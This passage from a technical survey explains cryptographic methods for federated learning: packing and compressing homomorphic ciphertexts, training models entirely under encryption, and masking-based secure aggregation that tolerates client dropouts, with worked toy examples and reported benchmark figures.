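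Quantising alone saves very little with lattice encryption. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 8 shortens a 124-bit modulus by only 8 bits, because most of the modulus is there to hold noise. Packing several weights into each coefficient helps much more, since the noise takes up the same space however many weights there are.

Clients could upload less by packing several weights into each message. The BFV formula given earlier requires a modulus greater than 2·t·E + t², where t is the number of possible messages and E is the largest final noise, about 97 bits long for 32 clients with full smudging. Three weights need 63 bits, so the modulus must be about 161 bits long. Each weight then takes 107 bits instead of 248, and the upload falls from 31 MB to 13.4 MB. Five weights need 105 bits, and the resulting modulus just fits under the 214-bit limit for 8,192 coefficients, which reduces the upload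 to 10.7 MB. The download of c1 and the decryption share shrink in the same proportion.

Packing weights together works only because the server does nothing but add. If it multiplied two packed coefficients, the weights inside them would mix. The software would also have to support messages this long, though three weights fit in a 64-bit machine word.

### Leaving part of the update unencrypted

Clients can also save bandwidth by encrypting only the parts of an update that seem sensitive. Wang and colleagues tested which bits of the model's parameters reveal private information by trying to reconstruct training data, trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, and measuring statistically how much each bit revealed about the data. They concluded that the high bits are safe to expose, so their clients encrypt only the others and pack them into batches. This cut communication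 to 1.65% of what ordinary Paillier requires, and the computation for encryption and decryption to 0.88%.

If the same percentage applied to the 512 MB upload, it would be about 8.4 MB. These savings are for the version in which all clients share one key. Wang and colleagues also describe a threshold version that protects against collusion.

The privacy argument for leaving some bits unencrypted is weaker than the one for full encryption. A ciphertext hides everything except its length as long as the underlying mathematical problem is hard. The argument for exposing some bits depends on which attacks the researchers tried and on which models, and a better attack could disprove it after the server has stored those bits.

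Zhu and colleagues go further by quantising each weight's update to −1, 0 or 1. The clients encrypt only a small part of what they send, and the server adds up the ciphertexts and the quantised updates separately. Then just enough clients to meet the threshold download the encrypted sum, which is much shorter than an encrypted model. In their tests, accuracy fell little or not at all.

However, quantised updates can still reveal what a user typed. In McMahan and colleagues' example of a model whose input is a tally of words, any entry of −1 or 1 would reveal to the server that the user had typed the corresponding word, even without showing how much the weight had changed.

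### Sending a seed instead of half the ciphertext

When a client encrypts with a secret key, the second half of the ciphertext is a random polynomial. The client can generate this polynomial from a short seed and send the seed in its place, and the server recreates the polynomial with the same function. In Zeppelin, a 32-byte seed replaces 65,536 bytes, so the ciphertext is almost exactly half as long. Encrypting 4,096 values is also faster, taking 4.76 milliseconds compared with 6.80 for secret-key encryption without the seed.

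This doesn't reveal anything new, because a is public anyway. But the client must generate the small encryption error from a different, secret seed. If the server could work out the error from the public seed, it could use the ciphertext to recover the key. Zeppelin uses two random number generators for this reason.

Under a collective public key, a client can't make this saving by sending a public seed in place of the second half of a ciphertext. The seed can't reproduce that half, which is a·u + e2, where u and e2 are the client's secret random numbers.

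The protocol by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, in which clients store their noise and remove it later, avoids this problem because clients encrypt with their own secret keys and all use the same a. With a 42-bit modulus and 2,048 coefficients, which the current tables allow, the update and the decryption share are 5.25 MB each. The total upload is therefore 10.5 MB, less than a quarter of the 46.5 MB under a collective key with full smudging. Clients also don't have to download c1, because they already have a.

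The price is a lower tolerance for dropouts, since every phone that completes the setup must upload something.

### Letting the server convert the ciphertext

A phone can avoid almost all ciphertext expansion by using a symmetric cipher, the kind of encryption that protects web traffic. Its output is about as long as its input. In hybrid homomorphic encryption, the phone encrypts its update with a symmetric key and encrypts only that short key homomorphically. The server then runs the symmetric cipher's decryption under homomorphic encryption, which produces a homomorphic ciphertext of the update without revealing the update to the server.

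Uploading the update now takes little more than 2 MB, down from 31 MB. But a phone that helps to decrypt still has to download c1 and upload a full-length share, so its total for the round falls only from 64 MB to about 35 MB.

Most of the work moves to the server. Matsumoto and colleagues cite conversion times of at least 6 seconds with BGV and 9 seconds with TFHE, and the server would have to convert each phone's update separately. Cryptographers have designed ciphers that are easier to convert, such as HERA and Rubato, which work with CKKS. *Presto* (2025) describes hardware that generates their keys with 47 and 75 times less energy than software, but a phone would need that hardware to benefit.

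The conversion also requires multiplications, unlike adding ordinary homomorphic ciphertexts. The clients' smudging noise must then hide the noise of a more demanding computation, and the server needs evaluation keys, which clients under a collective key have to create together. If the phones change every round, each new group would have to create these keys again, and the extra traffic could exceed the 29 MB each phone saves on its update.

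## What changes when all of training runs under encryption?

When clients encrypt their data and leave the training to the server, almost every operation involves a multiplication, whereas a server that only combines encrypted updates just has to add. A ciphertext can go through only a few multiplications in a row before someone has to refresh it, and training often takes thousands of refreshes. Whether the data owners can go offline during training depends on who does the refreshing.

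### One training step, multiplication by multiplication

CKKS stores a fraction as a whole number by multiplying it by a scale. At a scale of 1,000, 0.5 becomes 500 and 0.4 becomes 400. Their product is 200,000, which is 0.2 at a scale of one million, so the server divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale. This also divides the modulus by 1,000. Each division uses up one level, and the server can't multiply a ciphertext that has none left. Even multiplying by a public fraction such as 0.25 uses up a level, but addition doesn't.

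Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, shows how quickly the levels go. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score z. It then turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). For a record with inputs x and correct answer y, one training step replaces the weights w with

w − α·x·(sigmoid(w·x) − y)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the inputs are 1 and 2, the correct answer is 1 and α is 0.1. The score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The server can't compute the sigmoid exactly using only additions and multiplications, so it uses a polynomial:

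1/2 + z/4 − z³/48

For a score of 1, this gives 0.729, close to the true 0.731. The prediction is 0.271 too low, so the new weights are 0.227 and 0.454.

| Operation | Levels used so far |
|---|---|
| Multiply the weights by the inputs and add, giving z | 1 |
| Compute z², z/4 and −z/48 | 2 |
| Multiply z² by −z/48 | 3 |
| Multiply the prediction by α·x | 4 |

The client can compute α·x and α·x·y before encrypting, so those products use no levels. The step still uses four levels, two for the polynomial and two for the products with the data.

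*Scalable Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2020) gives the same count for batches of records, which is the depth of the polynomial plus two. Another way of arranging the numbers inside a ciphertext takes two more levels, because the server must multiply unwanted entries by zero. The paper's main setting used a polynomial of degree 5, which needs three levels, so a step took five or seven levels, depending on the arrangement. A fresh ciphertext had nine levels, so by this count it would run out during the second step.

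### When the polynomial leaves its range

The polynomial above is accurate only near zero. For a score of 5 it gives −0.85, which is impossible for a probability. Froelicher and colleagues fit a polynomial to the whole range of scores they expect. This makes it less accurate near zero but keeps it reasonable across the rest of the range. They must choose that range beforehand, for example by testing on artificial data with a similar distribution. If the scores drift outside it during training, the weights can go badly wrong while everything is still encrypted.

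A higher-degree polynomial is more accurate but can use more levels, and the gain can be small. On a set of brain recordings used to detect epileptic seizures, raising the degree from 3 to 7 improved accuracy from 83.7% to 83.9% and lengthened training from 120 to 128 seconds.

Neural networks are harder because every layer has its own products and its own activation, the function that replaces the sigmoid. The server also has to work backwards through the layers to compute how to change each weight. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for the number of levels this takes. With an activation of degree 3, each layer needs four levels going forward and five going back, so a three-layer network uses 27 for one forward and backward pass.

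A network designed for encryption can use fewer levels. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) uses the activation z² + z, which takes one level. It also attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer and trains the layer on that classifier's errors, so the server doesn't have to carry errors back from the end of the network. This saves three levels in a network with three hidden layers and 22 in one with ten.

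### Who refreshes the ciphertexts?

The server can do ordinary bootstrapping by itself, but bootstrapping also uses levels. Pirillo and Colombo's smallest network needs 8 levels for a training step and another 16 for bootstrapping, so refreshing a ciphertext uses two-thirds of its levels. To make room for these levels, the ciphertext needs 65,536 coefficients, four times as many as in Froelicher and colleagues' main setting.

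Pirillo and Colombo point out that bootstrapping in CKKS restores the levels but doesn't remove the noise. Small errors therefore stay in the weights from one step to the next. In their test on the MNIST digits, the precision of the weights dropped sharply after the first bootstrapping and then levelled off. The model's accuracy during training still matched that of an unencrypted copy.

If the clients hold a collective key, they can refresh a ciphertext together. Take the earlier example of three clients with the secrets 1, 1 and −1, and the encrypted sum (1686, 4321) modulo 10,000, which holds 6 at a scale of 1,000. They want the same message under a longer modulus, 1,000,000. They agree on a new public random number, say 271,828, and each client picks a secret mask. Each then sends the server two numbers. Leaving out the noise, these are:

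| Client | Secret | Mask | Secret × 4,321 + mask | −Secret × 271,828 − mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 4,821 | −272,328 |
| 2 | 1 | 900 | 5,221 | −272,728 |
| 3 | −1 | 1,100 | −3,221 | 270,728 |

The server adds the fourth column to 1,686 and gets 8,507, which is the message (6,007) plus the total of the masks (2,500). It then adds the last column, which removes the masks and encrypts the message again. The result is 734,179 modulo 1,000,000, and the new ciphertext is (734179, 271828). It still decrypts to 6, because 734,179 + 271,828 leaves a remainder of 6,007 when divided by 1,000,000.

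The server sees only the sum of the message and the masks. In practice, the masks must be far larger than the message to hide it, and their total must still fit within the old modulus, so the clients have to refresh before the levels run out. With 128 bits of masking and 34 bits per level, as in Froelicher and colleagues' main setting, they would have to keep almost four levels in reserve.

Collective refresh used to be far faster than server-side refresh. Froelicher and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds with 5 key holders and 0.61 seconds with 40, while the best server-side method they cite took about 26 seconds and was less secure.

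#### A dropout in the middle of a step

Collective refresh needs every key holder, just as n-of-n decryption does. If client 3 in the example goes offline, the server can't remove that client's part of the key. The server can detect the missing message, so it can wait. If it went ahead without it, the refreshed ciphertext would hold a meaningless number, and nobody would notice until someone decrypted the model.

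The group can face this risk several times per round, rather than once as with encrypted updates. Sav and colleagues trained their MNIST network for 1,000 rounds. If each pass uses 27 levels and each refresh provides six, the group needs about five refreshes per round, or 5,000 in all. If ten institutions each had an independent 0.01% chance of missing any one refresh, the training would finish without an interruption less than 1% of the time.

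For institutions, an interruption usually means a delay. The encrypted weights stay valid, so training can continue from the same point when the missing key holder returns. Froelicher and colleagues also suggest sharing each secret among the group so that some members can refresh ciphertexts without the others, though they list this as an extension and did not test it.

The traffic alone would be a problem for phones. In Froelicher and colleagues' main setting, a ciphertext is 2.6 megabytes, and each party sends about that much per refresh. Five thousand refreshes would come to 13 gigabytes per phone, even with only one ciphertext to refresh each time.

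### SPINDLE and POSEIDON

Two systems from the same laboratory in Lausanne, both published in 2021, showed that several institutions could train a model together entirely under encryption. SPINDLE, by Froelicher and colleagues, trains linear and logistic models, and POSEIDON, by Sav and colleagues, extends the method to neural networks.

In both systems, the institutions keep their records unencrypted on their own machines, and only the model is encrypted. Each institution multiplies its records by the encrypted weights to compute an encrypted gradient or update. One institution adds the results together and sends out the new encrypted model. Nobody can read the model at any point, even if all but one of the institutions collude, as long as they follow the protocol. But the institutions do the heavy computing themselves and must stay online for every refresh.

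| System and data | Institutions | Accuracy | Accuracy with pooled, unencrypted data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINDLE, breast cancer | 10 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 3 seconds |
| SPINDLE, epileptic seizures | 10 | 83.9% | 84.2% | 53 seconds |
| SPINDLE, MNIST | 10 | 86.2% | 87.3% | 9 minutes |
| POSEIDON, epileptic seizures | 10 | 90.4% | 93.6% | 14 minutes |
| POSEIDON, MNIST | 10 | 89.9% | 92.1% | 88 minutes |
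| POSEIDON, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 61.1% | 63.6% | 185 hours (estimated) |

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Sav and colleagues estimated the training time from shorter measurements and found the accuracy by simulating the method without encryption. SPINDLE trained a logistic model on a million artificial records, spread over 160 data providers, in under three minutes.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from splitting the data and replacing the activations with polynomials, and encryption adds very little to the loss. On the seizure data, an unencrypted version with the same polynomials and the same split reached 91.1% accuracy, and POSEIDON came within a percentage point of that. A single institution using its own tenth of the data reached 89.9%, so collaborating under encryption gained half a point. The gain was much larger on CIFAR-10, where an institution training alone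 on a fiftieth of the photographs reached only 28%.

The tests ran on a handful of servers with a simulated one-gigabit network, and neither paper reports what happened when a party went offline. Sav and colleagues also compared POSEIDON with FALCON, in which three servers compute on pieces of the data. With neural networks of the same size, POSEIDON took 73.1 hours to train and reached 96.2% accuracy on MNIST, while FALCON took 0.56 hours and reached 97.4%. But FALCON is secure only if at least two of its three servers are honest, while POSEIDON doesn't require an honest majority.

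### What a single graphics processor can train now

Since then, graphics processors (GPUs) have removed most of the speed advantage of collective refresh. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, refreshed a ciphertext of 32,768 numbers in 0.47 seconds on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, without help from any key holder. The ciphertexts in Froelicher and colleagues' test held a quarter as many numbers. A phone uploading at 10 megabits per second would need two seconds just to send its part of one refresh from that test.

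Mihara used the card to train a small neural network on 4,800 MNIST images, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Ten passes over the images took 49 minutes, and the model reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for an unencrypted copy. In a shorter run of 100 updates, the software ran about 49 times as fast on the card as on an ordinary processor and produced exactly the same weights on both. The software refreshes the weights only when the next update would need more levels than remain.

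This works out at about 62 milliseconds per image, compared with 53 for POSEIDON on ten servers. POSEIDON's images were four times as large and its network was bigger, so the two aren't equally efficient, but a single card can now do the kind of job that once took a group of servers. Sav and colleagues cite an older single-server system, by Nandakumar and colleagues, that needed 40 minutes for one batch of 60 images at a lower level of security. Mihara's card took about three seconds for a batch of 48.

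In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model under encryption, adapting an already trained model to a new task. They used a two-layer version of BERT, a 2018 model that classifies and compares texts. Most of its weights stayed fixed and unencrypted, and the server trained only some small additional matrices, a technique known as LoRA. They also replaced softmax, a standard function that is very hard to compute under encryption, with one that is easier to approximate.

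One batch of 16 texts took 651 seconds on an H200, a data-centre GPU. An earlier method by Rho and colleagues took 5,238 seconds when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same hardware. The server refreshed ciphertexts 919 times per batch, which took 407 seconds, or 63% of the 651 seconds. Many of these refreshes also applied an activation function, so the server didn't need a separate polynomial for it.

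On three standard language tests, the encrypted model scored 0.746 on average, compared with 0.750 for a model fine-tuned the same way without encryption. One of the tests, RTE, has about 2,500 training examples. At 41 seconds per example, five passes over them would take six days on one GPU.

In both of these projects, a single party owns the key, and Mihara states explicitly that the software doesn't support splitting it. The table sets them beside three other recent projects, only one of which splits the key among several organisations:

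| | What it trains | Who holds the key | Who refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirillo and Colombo | Small neural networks | One data owner | Server |
| Mihara | A small neural network | One data owner | Server |
| Zhang and colleagues | A small language model | One data owner | Server |
| *Private LoRA Fine-tuning* | Large language models | One data owner | Data owner |
| *HADES* | Models for several organisations | The organisations together | The organisations together |

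In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the server multiplies encrypted data by the model's public weights, and the data owner does everything that isn't a simple multiplication or addition. The owner decrypts the intermediate results to do this, then encrypts them afresh, so the levels never run out. It must therefore stay online for the whole of training. *HADES* (2026) describes several organisations that encrypt their data under a shared public key, refresh ciphertexts collectively and decrypt the result together, so training still depends on the key holders.

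Dropouts are not much of a problem with one owner, because the owner can upload its data, leave, and decrypt the model when it returns. Several owners could use the same software by encrypting their data under one owner's key, but that brings back the collusion risk of a shared secret key, which faster refreshing doesn't fix.

### From encrypted answers to encrypted training

The fastest progress has been in inference, where a trained model answers questions about encrypted data. In the conference tutorial *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) write that bootstrapping is often the main bottleneck and that existing systems are far from practical use. On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on encrypted text.

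*Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that Bel-0 starts to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, puts this at more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes. Bel-0 is still much slower than the same model without encryption. The company considers it suitable for summarising or classifying documents but not for live conversation, and advises using only test data for now.

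Zhang and colleagues' model has about 39 million weights, 200 times fewer than Llama 3.1 8B. In their test, training on a batch took 651 seconds, of which 372 went to the forward pass, the only part that inference requires. Training therefore took only 1.7 times as long as inference would, which doesn't explain the gap in size. But training repeats its pass for every example, several times over, while a question to Bel-0 needs only one answer. Errors also carry over from one training step to the next, whereas each new question starts with fresh ciphertexts.

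In 2027, Belfort plans to release a model designed for encrypted computing. It plans to follow this with special hardware, which it hopes will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029. Such hardware would also speed up server-side training, which relies on the same operations. If it made Zhang and colleagues' method ten times as fast, the six-day fine-tuning would take about 14 hours.

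### What does faster hardware leave to the clients?

Encrypted data is large, and a faster server doesn't make it smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the client turns each text of up to 128 tokens into 98,304 numbers and encrypts them as three ciphertexts, each with 65,536 coefficients and room for 12 levels. Stored in 64-bit words, the ciphertexts take up about 41 MB, while the original text might be 500 bytes.

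In the earlier example of federated learning with a million weights, a phone that helped decrypt uploaded 46.5 MB per round, no matter how many texts it had trained on. If it instead sent 100 short texts to the server for encrypted training, it would upload about 4 GB, but only once, since the server can reuse the ciphertexts for every pass.

A client could shrink this upload by giving the server more work, which becomes more attractive as servers get faster. It could send ciphertexts with only the three levels that refreshing requires and let the server restore the rest, which would cut each text to about 13 MB. Or it could encrypt its data with a compact symmetric cipher and have the server convert it to homomorphic ciphertexts.

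The evaluation keys are harder to shrink. Mihara's software uses 35 rotation keys for training, plus others for bootstrapping. Clients with a collective key have to make all of these together, while a single owner can make them alone. Mouchet and colleagues put each client's key material at about 3 GB for POSEIDON's MNIST network, which relies on collective refresh. Refreshing on the server instead requires more keys, and the keys are longer because the ciphertexts have four times as many coefficients.

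Mihara's method also switches briefly to a second secret key that consists mostly of zeros, which makes bootstrapping easier. If each client contributed a mostly-zero share of this key, the sum of the shares would have fewer zeros, so a large group would lose some of the benefit.

### Can data owners upload once and leave?

If a group completes this setup and the server does all the refreshing, the data owners can disconnect after uploading. The group then has to decrypt only once, at the end, instead of after each of several thousand rounds. If the decryption method doesn't require clients to be online together, they can send their decryption shares days apart, because all the shares apply to the same final ciphertext.

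Enough of the group must remain to decrypt the finished model. An n-of-n group can't do this if it permanently loses even one member during training, so a large group would need a lower threshold.

Decrypting only once also improves privacy, because no client sees the intermediate models that Shrikanth and colleagues used to recover other clients' sentences. The final model can still reveal something about the data. The clients' smudging noise must hide the noise left by a computation much longer than a sum.

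Encryption also prevents engineers from monitoring training. They normally check whether a model is improving, stop when it no longer does, and start again if the learning rate was wrong. Sav and colleagues chose their settings by trying several on unencrypted data, but a real group of data owners couldn't pool their unencrypted data to do this. Froelicher and colleagues propose letting the key holders decrypt how much the weights have changed between two rounds, so that they know when to stop. This requires the key holders to participate during training, and an unsuccessful run could still waste days of computing.

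Local training still suits phones better, since a phone can compute its own update and needs the server only for the sum. Encrypted training makes more sense for data owners who can't train locally or who want to keep the model secret from each other. Data owners also don't have to hold the key. Froelicher and colleagues describe a version of SPINDLE in which owners upload encrypted records to several cloud providers that are always online. The providers hold the pieces of the key and do the collective refreshing, and training takes only about 7% longer on encrypted records than on readable ones. The owners can then leave for good, if they trust at least one provider not to collude with the rest.

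## How do masking protocols handle dropouts?

When phones train locally, the server only has to add up their updates, and the phones can hide those updates without homomorphic encryption. In a masking protocol, each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before uploading it, and the masks cancel in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the best-known masking protocol in 2017 for phones that might drop out at any moment. They wanted it to use at most twice as much data as sending the updates unprotected.

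They acknowledge that threshold encryption can handle dropouts, but rejected it because such schemes either require a lot of computation or depend on extra trust. With Paillier, for example, a trusted third party must hand out the threshold decryption keys, or the clients must create them together in a computationally heavy protocol. This objection applies less to lattice schemes, where clients can make a collective key by adding up their public keys. But those clients still have to send decryption shares as long as the model, which masking avoids.

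### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose three clients again want the sum of 1, 2 and 3, this time modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random mask: 37 for clients 1 and 2, 58 for clients 1 and 3, and 81 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Client 1 uploads 1 + 37 + 58 = 96, and client 2 uploads 2 − 37 + 81 = 46. Client 3 computes 3 − 58 − 81 = −136 and uploads 64, which is the same number modulo 100. The server adds the three uploads and gets 206, or 6 modulo 100. Masking adds no noise, so the modulus only has to be large enough for the sum.

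A mask is as long as the update, so sending a different one to every other client would take too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into the same mask with a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a seed into a long list of random-looking numbers.

The seeds come from a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret over a public channel. In a toy version modulo 23, each client picks a secret number and publishes 5 raised to that power. With the secrets 6, 4 and 3, clients 1, 2 and 3 publish 8, 4 and 10. Client 1 raises client 3's 10 to the power of 6, and client 3 raises client 1's 8 to the power of 3. Both get 6, their shared seed. In the same way, clients 2 and 3 get 18, and clients 1 and 2 get 2. Suppose the generator expands the seeds 2, 6 and 18 into the masks 37, 58 and 81.

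### Removing an absent client's masks

If client 3 drops out before uploading, the server adds 96 and 46 and gets 42 modulo 100 instead of the correct answer, 3. The sum still contains the masks 58 and 81, which client 3's upload would have cancelled.

If client 3 drops out, the server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with it. But another client might drop out before answering, and the server would then need another round to recover that client's seeds. In the worst case, there could be as many rounds as clients. An earlier protocol, published in 2011, had each remaining client send the total of its leftover masks. That reply is as long as the update, and the protocol fails if any of these clients drops out during the recovery.

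Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each client split its secret key among the others beforehand, using Shamir's method. Suppose client 3's secret is 3, and any two of the three clients must be able to recover it. Client 3 computes each client's share from the line 3 + 4x modulo 11, where x is the client's number. It gives 7 to client 1 and 0 to client 2, and keeps 4. When client 3 drops out, the other two send their shares to the server, which recovers the secret by computing 2 × 7 − 0 = 14, or 3 modulo 11.

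The server now has client 3's secret. It raises the published keys, 8 and 4, to the power of 3, which gives the seeds 6 and 18, and expands these into the masks 58 and 81. Subtracting both masks from 42 leaves −97, or 3 modulo 100. This one secret is enough to remove all of client 3's masks, and the server can recover it as long as enough clients reply, no matter which ones.

### A second mask for clients who are only late

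Suppose client 3's upload of 64 is slow and arrives after the recovery. The server can then add 58 and 81 back and get 203, which reveals client 3's number, 3. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that the upload was missing.

To prevent this, each client also adds a self-mask made from its own random seed. It splits this seed among the other clients as well.

| Client | Number | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Upload |
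|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + 37 + 58 | 15 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | − 37 + 81 | 72 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | − 58 − 81 | 44 | 8 |

If all three clients upload, the total is 37. The clients help the server recover the three self-mask seeds, and subtracting the self-masks 15, 72 and 44 gives −94, or 6 modulo 100. If client 3's upload is missing, the total is 29. The server recovers the self-masks of clients 1 and 2, along with client 3's secret key, which gives it the pairwise masks 58 and 81. It computes 29 − 15 − 72 − 58 − 81 = −197, or 3 modulo 100. If client 3's upload of 8 arrives later, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get 47, but it can't remove the self-mask of 44.

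This works because the remaining clients reveal shares of only one secret for each client. If a client uploaded in time, they reveal shares of its self-mask seed, and if it didn't, they reveal shares of its secret key. A phone can therefore disconnect as soon as it has uploaded, as long as enough others stay to send their shares. Under n-of-n decryption, the round fails if any phone disconnects at this point.

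A dishonest server could tell half the clients that client 3 had uploaded and the other half that it hadn't, and so collect shares of both secrets. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues add a round in which the clients sign the list of uploads they have seen and check each other's signatures. They also require replies from more than half the clients if none collude with the server, and from more than two-thirds if up to a third might collude. These limits follow from the same overlap between groups that determined the threshold for decryption. The clients also need a trusted way to check each other's public keys, or the server could invent all of a client's partners and collect every share of that client's secrets.

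### Short seeds in place of long decryption shares

The protocol uses little bandwidth because the clients help the server recover seeds, whatever the length of the model. For a million 16-bit weights and 32 clients, its traffic compares with that of a collective key as follows:

| Data per client | Masking | Collective key, full smudging |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, including shares for dropout recovery | 6 KB | About 4 MB |
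| Upload of the update | 2.6 MB | 31 MB |
| Help with recovering the sum | 1 KB | 31 MB |

The last figure for the collective key is made up of a 15.5 MB download and a 15.5 MB upload. In masking, each reply is a list of 32 secret shares, all 32 bytes long.

With homomorphic encryption, clients have to apply their pieces of the collective key to the encrypted sum, one weight at a time. Revealing the key itself would take much less data than sending a million decryption shares, but the server could then decrypt every client's ciphertext as well as the sum. In masking, the server can safely receive the seeds of the self-masks, because the pairwise masks still protect each upload.

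Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 users, each submitting about a million 16-bit values, a client would transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits per value instead of 16 so that the sum fits. Keys and shares add only about 230 kilobytes. With 16,384 users and the same number of values per user, keys and shares add 3.7 megabytes, and the total rises to 3.62 times the unprotected amount.

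The key exchange relies on a less secure assumption than BFV does, because a large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman. A server that had stored the uploads could then remove the masks.

### What dropouts cost the server

Removing an absent client's masks takes little bandwidth but a lot of computation. For every client that drops out, the server has to regenerate the mask that client shares with each remaining client. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues measured the server's running time with updates of 100,000 values:

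| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

With 500 clients and 10% dropout, each of the 50 missing clients shares a mask with each of the 450 remaining clients, so the server must regenerate 22,500 masks. At 30% dropout, it must regenerate 150 × 350, or 52,500. In both cases, the server takes about 2.7 milliseconds per mask. A model with a million weights would take ten times as long, so recovering from 10% dropout would take about ten minutes.

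These are old figures from a Java prototype that ran on one thread of a workstation. They also assume that clients drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their secrets but before uploading. A modern server could divide the masks among many processor cores, but the number of masks still grows with the square of the group's size.

Dropouts hardly affect how much work the clients do. Each client in the group of 500 needed 0.85 seconds of computation, nearly all of it to generate masks.

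### Masks with only a few neighbours

The server has fewer masks to regenerate if each client shares masks with only some of the others, called its neighbours. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) showed that the number of neighbours needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size. Each client also splits its secrets only among its neighbours.

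Suppose each of 500 clients has 20 neighbours. If 50 clients drop out, each leaves behind about 18 masks, or 900 in total. The server regenerates these and the 450 self-masks, which makes 1,350 masks. At the speed of the 2017 prototype, this takes less than 4 seconds instead of 62.

The links between neighbours must connect the whole group. If clients 1 and 2 shared masks only with each other, their masks would cancel separately from everyone else's, and the server would learn the sum of those two updates. Dropouts can split a group this way even if it was connected at the start. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes two ways to choose neighbours. CCESA connects each pair of clients at random with a fixed probability. Bell and colleagues use a Harary graph, which gives each client about k neighbours and stays connected unless at least k clients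 leave.

Enough of each client's neighbours must also remain to recover its secret. If any 11 of 20 neighbours can do this and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping out, too few remain for about seven clients in a million. If this happens to even one client, the server can't remove that client's masks and the whole sum is unreadable. With 500 clients, this would happen in fewer than one round in 200.

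Privacy is the harder requirement. If 5% of clients collude with an honest-but-curious server, the chance that 11 of a given client's 20 neighbours are colluders is about one in two billion. A dishonest server could give the honest neighbours conflicting information about who had dropped out. It would then need only two colluders among the 20, and about a quarter of clients would have at least that many.

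Protection against a dishonest server therefore takes many more neighbours. For a group of 10,000, Bell and colleagues have each client communicate with 3% of the others, or about 300. Even if 5% of clients collude and 5% drop out, each update is hidden in a sum with at least 5,000 others. They assume that the server is honest while it collects the keys but may cheat afterwards. If the server stays honest-but-curious throughout, a billion clients could take part with the same computation and communication per client as the 2017 protocol needed for a thousand.

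Sparse masking also works for institutions. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) used double masking with a fixed number of neighbours to train models on brain recordings in simulated groups of 10, 40 and 70 hospitals. The basic version, which assumes an honest-but-curious server, had the lowest overhead of the secure versions. Adding signed messages and consistency checks to protect against a dishonest server increased computation, traffic and the length of each round.

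They also tested a way to check the server's sum. An independent notary publishes a random list of multipliers. Each client multiplies its update by the list, adds up the products and sends the result to the notary. The notary adds these results and sends the total to the clients, who multiply the server's sum by the same list and add up the products. If the two totals differ, the server's sum is wrong.

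### Recovering one mask for the whole group

*LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies mask reconstruction as a major bottleneck even with sparse graphs. Its protocol recovers only the total of the remaining clients' masks, so the server doesn't need to regenerate masks one by one.

In the toy example, the clients could drop the pairwise masks and use only 15, 72 and 44. Each client would split its mask into Shamir shares for the others, then upload its masked value, which is 16, 74 or 47. If client 3 drops out, clients 1 and 2 each add up the shares they hold of the masks 15 and 72 and send the result to the server. Because Shamir shares can be added, the server recovers the sum of the two masks, 87, without learning either one. It subtracts 87 from 16 + 74 and gets 3. If client 3's 47 arrives late, its mask of 44 is still secret.

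The server's computation no longer grows with the number of dropouts. In *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) compare how the server's computation grows with the number of clients, N. For a fixed model size, it is proportional to N² in the 2017 protocol, roughly N log N with sparse graphs, and log N in LightSecAgg. They left the 2017 protocol out of their speed tests because its inefficiency was already well documented.

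However, clients have to send more data during setup. Ordinary seeds can't replace the masks here, because expanding the sum of two seeds doesn't give the sum of their masks. Clients have to share whole masks, though they can pack several numbers into each share. Suppose 100 clients plan for at most 20 dropouts and 33 colluders. Then 80 points determine the polynomial that hides the numbers, and secrecy requires 33 random values, which leaves room for 47 numbers. Each share is 1/47 as long as the model, so a client sends about two model lengths in total, or 6 megabytes for a million weights.

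#### How much can such protocols save?

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) calculates the least data that protocols like this must send. "Information-theoretic" means that the protocols are secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. This rules out short seeds, because such an attacker could try every seed. The analysis assumes that the server is honest-but-curious and that nobody drops out during setup.

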